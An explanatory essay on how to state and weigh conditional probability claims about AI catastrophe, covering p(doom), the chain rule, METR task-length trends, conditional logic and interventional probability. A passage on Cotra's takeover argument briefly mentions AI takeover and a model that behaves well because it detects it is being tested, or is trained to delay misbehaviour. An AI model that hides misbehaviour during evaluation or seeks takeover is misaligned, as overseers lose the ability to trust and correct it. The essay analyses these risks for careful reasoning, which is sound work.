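# How to State and Evaluate Conditional Probability Claims in Arguments About AI Risk

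## What a conditional risk claim says

A conditional risk claim states that some harm will follow, or will probably follow, if a certain condition holds. Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence rely heavily on such claims. A typical one is "if this trend continues, catastrophe follows", where the trend is usually growth in what AI systems can do, and the catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who argue about these dangers also cite "p(doom)", the overall probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The same person can sincerely hold an alarming conditional claim and a fairly modest p(doom), although the two may seem inconsistent at first.

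*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It states that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It also states that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. Does a reader contradict herself if she accepts both statements, expects governments to respond in time, and concludes that humanity will probably survive?

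Everyday speech suggests that she can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of someone whose partner is about to go away, who doesn't expect to need to get in touch but is sure that a phone number will be necessary if the need arises. This doesn't sound contradictory, because the confidence is about what happens if the need arises and the doubt is about whether it will. The AI case has the same structure, but it is harder to follow because people are usually only partly confident both that the condition will hold and that the outcome will follow if it does, so it helps to state these probabilities as numbers.

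### Credences and suppositions

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.7 in that proposition. In a sentence of the form "if X, then Y", X is the antecedent and Y is the consequent.

The conditional probability of Y given X, written P(Y|X), is the probability of Y on the supposition that X is true. To arrive at it, a person supposes that X holds, sets aside every possibility in which X fails, and asks how much of what remains contains Y. In symbols:

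P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X), provided that P(X) is above zero.

This is the ratio formula. The proviso matters in practice as well as in the arithmetic. If a person is certain that the trend will stop, she has no cases to consider when she supposes that it continues, so she can't get an answer from the formula.

Multiplying both sides by P(X) turns the ratio formula into the chain rule:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X).

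In words, the probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second on the supposition of the first. Thomas Bayes stated the rule in an essay of 1763, and in 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey made it a "fundamental law of partial belief". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a bag of balls. If 70% of the balls are red, and 60% of the red ones have a black spot, then a ball picked at random has a 42% chance of being red with a black spot. The rule extends to as many steps as one likes, so long as each new probability supposes everything before it. For three events A, B and C:

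P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

### An invented forecaster

Suppose a forecaster is thinking about two propositions:

- X: AI capability keeps growing at its present rate until 2032.
- Y: an AI-caused catastrophe happens by 2040.

An imaginary forecaster gives X a probability of 0.30. Her probability for Y given X is 0.40. Her probability for Y given that X is false is 0.05, since slower growth could still end badly. I invented these numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't need to be realistic for the example to work.

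How likely does she think a catastrophe is overall? The law of total probability gives the answer. Take the risk in each possible case, weight it by the probability of that case, and add up the results:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X)

P(Y) = 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.12 + 0.035 = 0.155.

Her unconditional risk is therefore 15.5%. Laying out all four combinations of X and Y makes it easier to see where that figure comes from:

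| | Catastrophe by 2040 (Y) | No catastrophe by 2040 (not Y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues to 2032 (X) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Growth does not continue (not X) | 0.035 | 0.665 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.155 | 0.845 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells cover every possibility without overlap, so they sum to 1. Some readers find it easier to think of 1,000 equally likely futures. Growth continues in 300 of them, and 120 of those 300 end in catastrophe. Growth falters in the other 700, and 35 of those end in catastrophe. In total, 155 of the 1,000 futures end in catastrophe.

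A 40% conditional estimate is consistent with a 15.5% unconditional one because the forecaster doubts that the condition will hold. The same is true of a much more confident conditional estimate. If she raised P(Y|X) to 0.90 and left her other two numbers alone, her overall risk would be 0.27 + 0.035, or 30.5%. She would be 90% sure that continued growth ends in catastrophe, but would still put the chance of no catastrophe at 69.5%. The gap between her two estimates shrinks as she becomes more confident that the condition will hold, and as P(X) approaches 1, her overall risk approaches her conditional one.

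The table also helps distinguish four probabilities that are consistent with one another but often confused, since any of them might be called "the risk from continued AI progress" in casual conversation. The 0.12 in the first cell is the forecaster's probability that growth continues *and* catastrophe follows. Her probability of catastrophe is 0.40 if growth continues, and 0.155 whether or not it does. If she learned only that a catastrophe had happened, she would think it about 77% likely that growth had continued (0.12 divided by 0.155).

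### Why the difference matters

Economists have run into the same distinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study what happens to human welfare if transformative AI (TAI) arrives, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans. They note that p(doom) typically refers to the probability of human extinction within this century, and they write p(doom|TAI) for extinction following the arrival of TAI. Their model then builds up the overall figure in steps:

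- p₁ is the probability that TAI arrives within some set period.
- p₂ is the probability, if it arrives, that it takes over the important decisions and humans can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the probability, if it takes over, that its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the probability, if its goals are good at first, that it can't correct them when they later go wrong.

There are two routes to doom, one with bad goals from the start and one with goals that go bad later. The chain rule gives the probability of each route, and their sum is the total:

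p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless TAI arrives. Both terms in their total therefore contain p₁, so dividing the total by p₁ gives p(doom|TAI). This would not work for the invented forecaster, who sees some risk even if growth falters. Dividing her total of 0.155 by 0.30 gives about 0.52, but her actual estimate of p(doom|TAI) is 0.40.

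They fill in the formula for several stylised scenarios, choosing inputs that make the totals roughly match public estimates by well-known people. They warn against attributing the inputs, which are illustrations, to those people. The last column below is calculated by division from the paper's numbers.

| Scenario | Probability that TAI arrives | p(doom) | Risk given TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 48% | 68% |
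| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 19% | 37.5% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.38% | 1.9% |

Someone who held the "Radically Agnostic" numbers and someone who held the "Machines of Loving Grace" numbers would give nearly the same p(doom), but they would disagree by almost a factor of two about how dangerous TAI would be. If both learned that TAI was certain to arrive, and nothing else in their views changed, one would raise their p(doom) from 19% to 37.5% and the other would keep theirs the same.

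Using the wrong figure can reverse a decision. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the much faster economic growth that an AI takeover might bring. Under their baseline assumptions, which include growth of 30% a year, the planner should go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction at the moment of takeover is below 0.28%. In their most optimistic scenario, "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI", p₁ is 0.5 and the other three probabilities are 0.01 each. The overall p(doom) is then about 0.01%, well under the threshold. But the threshold applies to p₃, the risk once a takeover has happened, which is 1% in this scenario, more than three times too high. A planner who compared the overall figure with the threshold would therefore go ahead when they should refuse. This mistake is easy to make because Growiec and Prettner themselves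 use the label "p(doom)" when they state the 0.28% limit.

The limit depends heavily on the assumed aversion to risk. If that aversion is lower and everything else stays the same, the calculated limit rises from 0.28% to about 45%. This is a reason to distrust 0.28% as a guide to policy, but whatever the right limit is, the planner still has to compare it with the risk at takeover.

### Numbers that arrive without their condition

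Public estimates often don't make clear whether they are overall or conditional probabilities. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. The figure spread because Irving was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. It reads like an overall probability, but people who compile such estimates have since recorded it as conditional on somebody creating superintelligence. Irving disclaims any precision, but the difference between the two readings is still large. A reader who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving, and who sees no comparable danger without it, would get an overall risk of 30% from the conditional reading, rather than 50%.

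In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024), Isaac King complained that the term can mean several different things, including that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, that humanity dies shortly after the arrival of human-level AI, or that it dies shortly after the arrival of superintelligence. King argues that these could have "wildly different probabilities", and that people who disagree about one may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with another.

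Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and perhaps the best-known pessimist in the field, also dislikes the term. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, his first objection is that "you want action-conditional doom", the probability of doom given some course of action. The post itself recommends only that people separate the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions" from the probability of doom all things considered. The first depends on how hard superintelligence is to handle, and the second also depends on how competently humanity handles it.

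A commenter on the post objected that the first number may greatly overstate the danger, because it assumes present techniques, which will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence. The commenter added that listeners will mistake the number for a forecast of what will actually happen. This is a fair concern about how people interpret such numbers, and a reason not to quote the conditional figure alone. If anything, it strengthens the case for giving both figures with their conditions attached.

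Four cells and some multiplication solve the simplest form of the puzzle, but only because the invented forecaster's probabilities were all given in advance. Real people have to settle on their probabilities one at a time, and each one limits what the others can be. Anyone who accepts the forecaster's 0.30 and 0.40, for example, has already ruled out an overall risk of 10%. The word "if" is also more complicated than the ratio formula suggests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reports "surprisingly little agreement" about which logic it follows.

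A conditional risk claim first needs a definite X. Bensinger and colleagues warn about superintelligence built with "anything like" the field's current understanding or methods. Two readers could disagree about whether a system trained in 2030 by some new technique fits that description, and they would then be giving probabilities for different conditions under the same wording. The invented example has the same weakness, because it refers to AI capability growing "at its present rate" but includes no measure of capability to check this against.

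## Wording the "if" clause: which trend, for how long, and with what human response

To turn "if the trend continues" into a claim that others can assess, its author has to specify:

1. the quantity, and who measures it
2. the rate, the period it comes from, and whether faster growth also counts
3. the date on which the trend may stop
4. the outcome, and the date by which it happens
5. what people do about the danger in the meantime.

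In the invented example, the outcome is the easiest part to define. "Catastrophe" can keep the meaning it has had so far, with the end of 2040 as the deadline.

### Choosing the quantity

If a claim begins "if training compute keeps growing", compute could level off and the condition fail while the growth in capability that worried the writer continued. Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training a model. A writer might choose it because laws already use it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published data on the models of Anthropic, the AI company where Kaplan is chief science officer. A Chinese account of that post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have dominated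 recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, although compute remains important for research.

Pretraining loss is another candidate. It measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for good results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on progress. Kaplan objects that it doesn't capture whatever reinforcement learning adds, and OpenAI's models illustrate the problem. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

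| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below o1 and o3. Kaplan also warns that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. If governments or companies set a limit based on loss, the trend might appear to stop simply because developers had a reason to make their loss look worse.

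Benchmark scores are closer to what people care about, but they have no natural unit. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Scores could rise by a steady five points a year while growth in capability speeds up or slows down. An author can still use a benchmark score in an "if" clause, as long as the clause is about the score itself and a separate argument connects the score to catastrophe.

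### METR's task-length trend

The best-known trend with an easily understood unit comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR's researchers estimate how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do them. They then run an AI agent on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

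*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes. Progress since then has been faster than some people who follow it professionally expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours to about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by December.

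The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR later estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Cotra also doubts that task length is still a meaningful measure for work lasting weeks or months, since a team can usually break a large project into shorter jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of almost any size.

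*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Weaker judgment matters for a risk claim because a takeover, or AI research without human help, might depend on judgment. The task-length trend could continue while judgment lagged, and someone who expected this would give a lower P(Y|X) than someone who expected the two to rise together.

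AI may also perform much better on tests than at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from benchmarks, with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for their internal work. The benchmark lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam reconstructed the benchmark lengths from other scores, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. Even so, a claim about "the length of tasks AI can do" needs to specify whose tasks and what success rate.

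The growth rate looks like a safer basis for an "if" clause than a specific horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress in difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

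### Which rate, and until when

A claim about the "present rate" of progress also needs to specify the period over which that rate is measured. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration on Epoch's own index, starting in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration on METR's time horizon, starting that October. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report a much larger change. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, while METR found no comparable jump in the capabilities index.

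Small differences in a growth rate become enormous over several years. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, where Kwa and colleagues gave seven for the trend since 2019. Suppose that the horizon starts at 16 hours in January 2027 and grows until January 2032, which is 60 months:

- Doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 380, to some 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time human work.
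- Doubling every four months multiplies it by about 33,000, to some 524,000 hours, or more than 260 years of work.

Both could be described as "the trend continues", but few people would assign them the same risk. Even "until 2032" is ambiguous. If it includes 2032, the trend that doubles every four months goes through three more doublings, an eightfold increase.

The invented forecaster's condition could now read:

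> X: From January 2027 to the end of 2031, the 50% time horizon of the best public AI agents, as measured by METR, doubles at least once every seven months on average.

"At least" means that faster growth counts. She should also name someone to judge whether the condition was met if METR stops measuring, which is a real possibility given the trouble with long tasks. We will assume that she meant the reworded condition all along, so her probabilities of 0.30 for X and 0.40 for Y given X still stand. A real forecaster who reworded her condition this much would have to estimate both again.

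### What people do in the meantime

Her 0.40 already includes a guess about how people will behave. Let R stand for an effective response, meaning new measures that substantially reduce the danger from continued growth. She thinks that if growth continues, there is an even chance of such a response. With it, the risk of catastrophe is 0.10. Without it, the risk is 0.70. The all-in conditional risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

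P(Y|X) = P(Y|X,R) × P(R|X) + P(Y|X, not R) × P(not R|X)

P(Y|X) = 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.35 = 0.40.

In the earlier picture of 1,000 possible futures, growth continues in 300. People respond effectively in 150 of those, and 15 of these end in catastrophe. In the other 150, people don't respond effectively, and 105 end in catastrophe. The total is still 120 catastrophes.

Her no-response risk of 0.70 is, strictly, the risk if growth continues and people take no new measures. "Not R" also covers measures that people try but that fail, and the example assumes the risk is 0.70 in those cases too. In practice, a failed attempt could make the risk lower than that, or higher if it gave people false confidence.

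Suppose she says "if this trend continues, there's a 70% chance of catastrophe", meaning the no-response risk. A critic replies that 70% is far too high and that 40% is more reasonable, because governments and companies will probably do something. They may agree about every number in the formula even though their estimates are 30 points apart. They can find out by asking each other for P(R|X) and for the risk with and without a response. People can also mistake a disagreement about politics for one about technology. If her estimates of the risk with and without a response stay fixed, the all-in risk is 16% when the chance of an effective response is 90%, and 64% when that chance is 10%.

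R should be defined as precisely as X. If "effective" means that catastrophe doesn't happen, P(Y|X,R) is zero by definition and the formula is useless. A better definition describes what people do, for example "by the end of 2029, every company training frontier models must pass outside safety tests before deploying them". The forecaster can then judge how well that would work, and her 0.10 accounts for the chance that it fails.

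R must also be compatible with X. If governments stop AI development in 2028, the trend doesn't continue, so that future belongs under "not X". A reader who says "governments would never let it get that far" is disputing P(X), the 0.30, and has given no reason to change P(Y|X). Some measures could change both probabilities. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment research instead. The delay could affect whether the trend continues, and the research could affect how dangerous its continuation would be.

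The gap between 0.70 and 0.10 doesn't by itself show how much a campaign for such measures would achieve, because learning that people have responded is different from making them respond.

### Why an extra condition can reverse the claim

"If you leave that pan on the stove, the kitchen will catch fire" can be good advice even though "if you leave that pan on the stove and your neighbour turns it off, the kitchen will catch fire" is false. Logicians call the step from "if X, Y" to "if X and Z, Y" strengthening the antecedent. It is not a valid general rule in any of the nine systems of conditional logic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares. The step can fail because an added condition can change the probability of the outcome. The forecaster puts the risk at 0.40 given X, but at 0.10 given X and R, and at 0.70 given X and not R.

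Adding a condition is fairly safe when the condition was to be expected anyway. Six of the nine systems include a rule to this effect, called cautious monotonicity: if X normally brings both Y and Z, then X and Z together normally bring Y. Probability theory gives a version with numbers. The futures in which X and Z hold but Y fails can't outnumber all the futures in which X holds and Y fails, so

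P(not Y|X,Z) ≤ P(not Y|X) / P(Z|X).

Suppose someone puts the risk given X at 95%, leaving a 5% chance of avoiding the outcome. If Z is 90% likely given X, the chance of avoiding the outcome given both is at most 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6%, so the risk is at least 94%. If Z is only 5% likely given X, that maximum rises to 100%, so the risk given both could be anything from 0% to 100%. We can therefore infer little from a 95% conditional claim about what would happen after an unlikely but determined response.

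For the same reason, heeding a warning doesn't refute it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The recovery doesn't show that the chemists were wrong, because their warning was about continued emissions.

Avoiding catastrophe after people respond doesn't prove a warning right either. Compare the forecaster with a sceptic who thinks the risk given X is 0.10 whether or not anyone responds. Suppose growth continues, people respond, and 2040 passes without catastrophe. Both gave that outcome a 90% chance if people responded, so it favours neither. If people had not responded and there had still been no catastrophe, the result would have favoured the sceptic by three to one, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 90% chance and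 the forecaster only 30%. This comparison is fair only if the forecaster said beforehand what would count as a response. Otherwise she can point to some minor measure afterwards and claim that it prevented a catastrophe.

### Two published "if" clauses

In July 2022 Cotra published an essay arguing that "without specific countermeasures", the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover. She assumed that companies would race to train the most powerful models they could, and that training on human feedback across many kinds of tasks would be enough to produce AI that could advance science by itself. As for human behaviour, she assumed what she called a naive safety effort, in which companies work to make their products behave well from day to day but take no special precautions against takeover.

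In the formula's terms, Cotra argued that the no-response risk was high. She left open how likely the countermeasures were and how well they would work, so nobody can calculate an all-in risk from her claim alone. Her essay challenged the hope that ordinary commercial incentives to make AI well behaved would be enough, and to test that hope she had to suppose that companies did nothing more. An overall estimate would have mixed her answer with a guess about how diligent companies would be.

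The phrase "specific countermeasures" has since become harder to apply. Anthropic now runs automated audits for misaligned behaviour, so one reader might say the condition already fails. Another might reply that an audit counts only if it would catch a model that behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. Cotra herself argued that punishing early warning signs could train a model to delay misbehaviour. Training has also shifted towards reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and it is debatable whether that still counts as human feedback on diverse tasks.

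Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and a similarly limited understanding of AI. Their claim is much stronger than Cotra's, because they expect even careful builders' precautions to fail as long as methods and understanding stay roughly as they are. They would put P(Y|X,R) close to P(Y|X, not R) when R is any safety measure of the present kind. They recommend an international halt instead, which would work by making the "if" clause false.

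They therefore accept a good deal of antecedent strengthening. What they mean implies "If anyone builds it with current techniques and tries hard to be safe, everyone dies", although an ordinary "if" wouldn't. A critic who thinks careful companies could build it safely disagrees with them directly but might not disagree with Cotra.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will be built. They argue that the outcome is easy to predict and the timing is hard, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt but nobody can predict the path of each molecule. A more serious gap is that they don't define what counts as "remotely like" current techniques. If better algorithms are driving most of the growth in capability, as Kaplan says, then techniques are changing all the time, and Yudkowsky and Soares need to say which changes would put a system outside their claim.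 Otherwise, a defender could reclassify any superintelligence that turned out to be harmless as the product of new techniques.

They prefer a conditional to an overall number partly because, as Yudkowsky said in explaining his dislike of p(doom), the danger of the technology and the competence of the human response are separate questions. Another reason is that the book is meant to persuade governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so an overall estimate would have to include a forecast of whether they succeed in persuading them. A low estimate might reflect only optimism about their own campaign, and readers could easily take it as a sign that the campaign was unnecessary.

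## Choosing how the "if" is to be read

Suppose someone asks the forecaster how confident she is that if growth continues, catastrophe follows. Depending on how she reads "if", she could correctly answer 82% or 40% from the numbers she already has, or 28% with a few more assumptions about cause and effect.

| Reading of "if X, Y" | The question it answers | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | How likely is it that growth falters or catastrophe happens? | 0.82 |
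| Conditional probability | How likely is catastrophe, on the supposition that growth continues? | 0.40 |
| Interventional probability | How likely is catastrophe if somebody makes growth continue? | 0.28 |

### The material reading

The material conditional is the statement "either not X, or Y", which is false only when X is true and Y is false. Gottlob Frege built modern logic on it in 1879, and it works well in mathematics. In the forecaster's table, X is true and Y false in the cell with probability 0.18, so

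P(not X or Y) = 1 − P(X and not Y) = 1 − 0.18 = 0.82.

The statement is true in 820 of every 1,000 futures, but in 700 of those it is true only because growth falters. Those 700 futures tell us nothing about what continued growth would lead to. On this reading, the claim "if growth continues, there will be no catastrophe" is even more probable, at 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, so the forecaster would have to call both claims probable. Her conditional probabilities for the same two claims are 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to 1, as they should for opposite predictions about the same case.

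A fair die shows the same effect. Suppose the claim is "if it lands on an even number, it lands on six". The material conditional is true for one, three, five and six, so its probability is 2/3. But only one of the three even numbers is a six, so the conditional probability is 1/3. The two probabilities are equal only if X is certain or has no chance of happening without Y. Otherwise the material conditional has the higher probability, because the cases where X holds and Y fails are a larger share of the X cases than of all cases.

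The gap is widest when X is unlikely. Dorothy Edgington, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on indicative conditionals, describes a person who thinks the Republicans won't win an election and who also rejects the claim that if they win, they will double income tax. These opinions are sensible together, but the material reading makes them grossly inconsistent, because anyone who expects the Republicans to lose must think the conditional is probably true. In another of Edgington's examples, you are 90% sure that Sue won't be offered a job, and you think there is a 10% chance that she'll decline if she gets an offer. On the material reading, the probability of "if Sue gets an offer, she'll decline it" is 91%.

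The philosopher Paul Grice defended the material reading by distinguishing what is true from what is helpful to say. If you tell someone "you won't eat those and live" about some wholesome mushrooms, and they leave the mushrooms alone, you have said something true but misleading. On this view, "if the Republicans win, they will double income tax" may likewise be probably true but odd to assert. Edgington replies that the problem affects what people believe as well as what they say. A person can privately disbelieve the claim about income tax without being irrational, and no rule of conversation explains that.

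Few people writing about AI would adopt the material reading on purpose, but it is easy to adopt by accident when rephrasing an "or" statement as an "if" statement. An author may be rightly confident that "either AI progress slows down or we get a catastrophe", mainly because they expect progress to slow down. That doesn't justify the same confidence that "if progress doesn't slow down, we get a catastrophe". In Edgington's example, someone who expects rain can be very confident that it will rain or snow, and still think it unlikely that if it doesn't rain, it will snow.

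### What people mean by "if"

Psychologists have tested which reading people use. In 2003 Jonathan Evans, Simon Handley and David Over told participants how many cards of each kind were in a pack, and asked how likely a claim such as "if the card is yellow, it has a circle on it" was to be true of a card drawn at random. About half the participants gave the conditional probability. Most of the others gave the probability that the card was yellow *and* had a circle. Hardly anyone gave the probability of the material conditional.

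The "and" answer seems to be partly a shortcut. In 2011 Andrew Fugard and colleagues showed people the six sides of each of 71 dice, one die at a time, and asked how sure they were that a conditional would be true of the side that landed face up. The share of people who gave the conditional probability rose from around 40% at the start to nearly 80% by the end, and most of those who switched had started with the "and" answer.

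Over and colleagues (2007) found much the same with everyday causal claims, which are closer to forecasts about AI than cards and dice are. Participants had to supply their own probabilities, and the conditional probability was by far the best predictor of how likely they judged the "if" sentence to be.

The conditional probability is therefore the sensible default for a published claim. Some readers may still take the forecaster's sentence to be about growth *and* catastrophe, and expect a figure near her 12%. She can guard against this by writing "supposing that growth does continue, I put the risk at 40%". Philosophers disagree about whether a conditional states a fact that could have a probability of its own, but she can report her 40% without settling that question.

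### Learning that growth continues, and making it continue

The 40% is the right figure for someone who learns that growth has continued, but it may be wrong for someone deciding whether to make growth continue, because learning that it has continued is also evidence about the conditions that produced it.

Let W stand for weak oversight, meaning that governments and companies supervise AI development only loosely. The forecaster thinks weak and strong oversight are equally likely. Weak oversight makes it easier for growth to continue and makes continued growth more dangerous.

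| | Probability | Chance that growth continues | Risk if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak oversight (W) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Strong oversight (not W) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

These risks fit her earlier figures of 0.10 with an effective response and 0.70 without one, if that response is certain under strong oversight and has a 40% chance under weak oversight. The probability of growth is still 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

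If she learns that growth has continued, she should suspect that oversight is weak, since that is where growth usually continues. The probability of weak oversight rises from 0.5 to 0.25/0.30, or five in six:

P(Y|X) = 5/6 × 0.46 + 1/6 × 0.10 = 0.40.

Now suppose that somebody makes growth continue, by a method that leaves oversight as it is. The fact that growth continues is then no evidence about oversight, which stays at even odds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do(X)" for this kind of supposition:

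P(Y|do(X)) = 0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.28.

The missing 12 points were never an effect of growth. They came from what growth revealed about oversight.

A forecaster, or anyone preparing for a future they can't influence, needs the conditional probability, 0.40. An insurer who hears in 2032 that growth continued should price in everything the news implies, including weak oversight. A government considering subsidies that would guarantee continued growth needs the 0.28, and should compare it with the 0.155 risk it faces if it does nothing. The subsidies would add 12.5 percentage points of risk. Using the conditional 0.40 would put the increase at 24.5 points, almost twice as much.

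A government that wants to stop growth also needs to estimate the risk if somebody prevents growth from continuing. Suppose this is 0.05 whatever the state of oversight. A decision made today to prevent growth would then cut the risk from 0.155 to 0.05, a modest gain because growth would probably have faltered anyway. If the government already knew that growth would continue unless it stepped in, the gain would be much larger, from 0.40 to 0.05. The second comparison starts from 0.40 because by then the government has learned something about oversight, which it should take into account.

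"Making growth continue" also doesn't specify a method. Subsidies might not affect oversight, but a government could get the same growth by repealing safety rules. If the repeal made weak oversight certain, the risk would be 0.46, higher than either of the other figures. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) warns that using do() for both an operation in a mathematical model and an action in the world can obscure this sort of problem. Anyone applying the model to a real action has to argue that the action changes only what the model assumes it changes.

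Readers can't tell from the word "if" alone which supposition the author has in mind. Edgington (2008), in *Counterfactuals*, discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, "if it rains tomorrow, the roads will be slippery". The sentence sounds causal, but it can be reasonable even when rain wouldn't make the roads slippery. Suppose the roads drain perfectly, and the speaker has a leaflet, possibly a hoax, in which the council predicts rain and announces that it will oil the roads tomorrow. Rain would suggest that the leaflet is genuine and therefore that the roads will be oily. Edgington concludes that no conditional forces a causal reading unless it contains causal words such as "make" or "result".

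Experiments by Steven Sloman and David Lagnado, published in 2005, support the same conclusion. Participants generally understood that you can infer something about an event's usual causes when you observe it, but not when somebody has forced it to happen. They drew this distinction reliably when a relationship was described as "A causes B", but much less consistently with "if A then B". An author who means the interventional probability should therefore write something like "if governments subsidised AI so that growth continued, this would raise the risk to 28%".

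### Nearest worlds and the 100 straws

Another way to suppose that X is true is to imagine the world changed as little as possible to make it true. In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a rule for probabilities, now called imaging. As *About Updating* (2013) defines it, each possible world where X is false transfers all its probability to the closest world where X is true, and worlds where X is already true keep the probability they had. Ordinary conditioning instead scales up the probabilities of all the worlds where X is true by the same factor.

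The two rules can give very different answers. In an example that Edgington learned from James Studd, you draw one of 100 straws at random. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. How likely is it that if your straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm? Ten straws are over 10 cm and only one of those is under 15 cm, so the conditional probability is 1/10. Imaging instead moves the probability of each 10 cm straw to the most similar straw that is over 10 cm, which is the 11 cm one. That straw then has its own 1/100 plus another 90/100, so the answer is 91/100.

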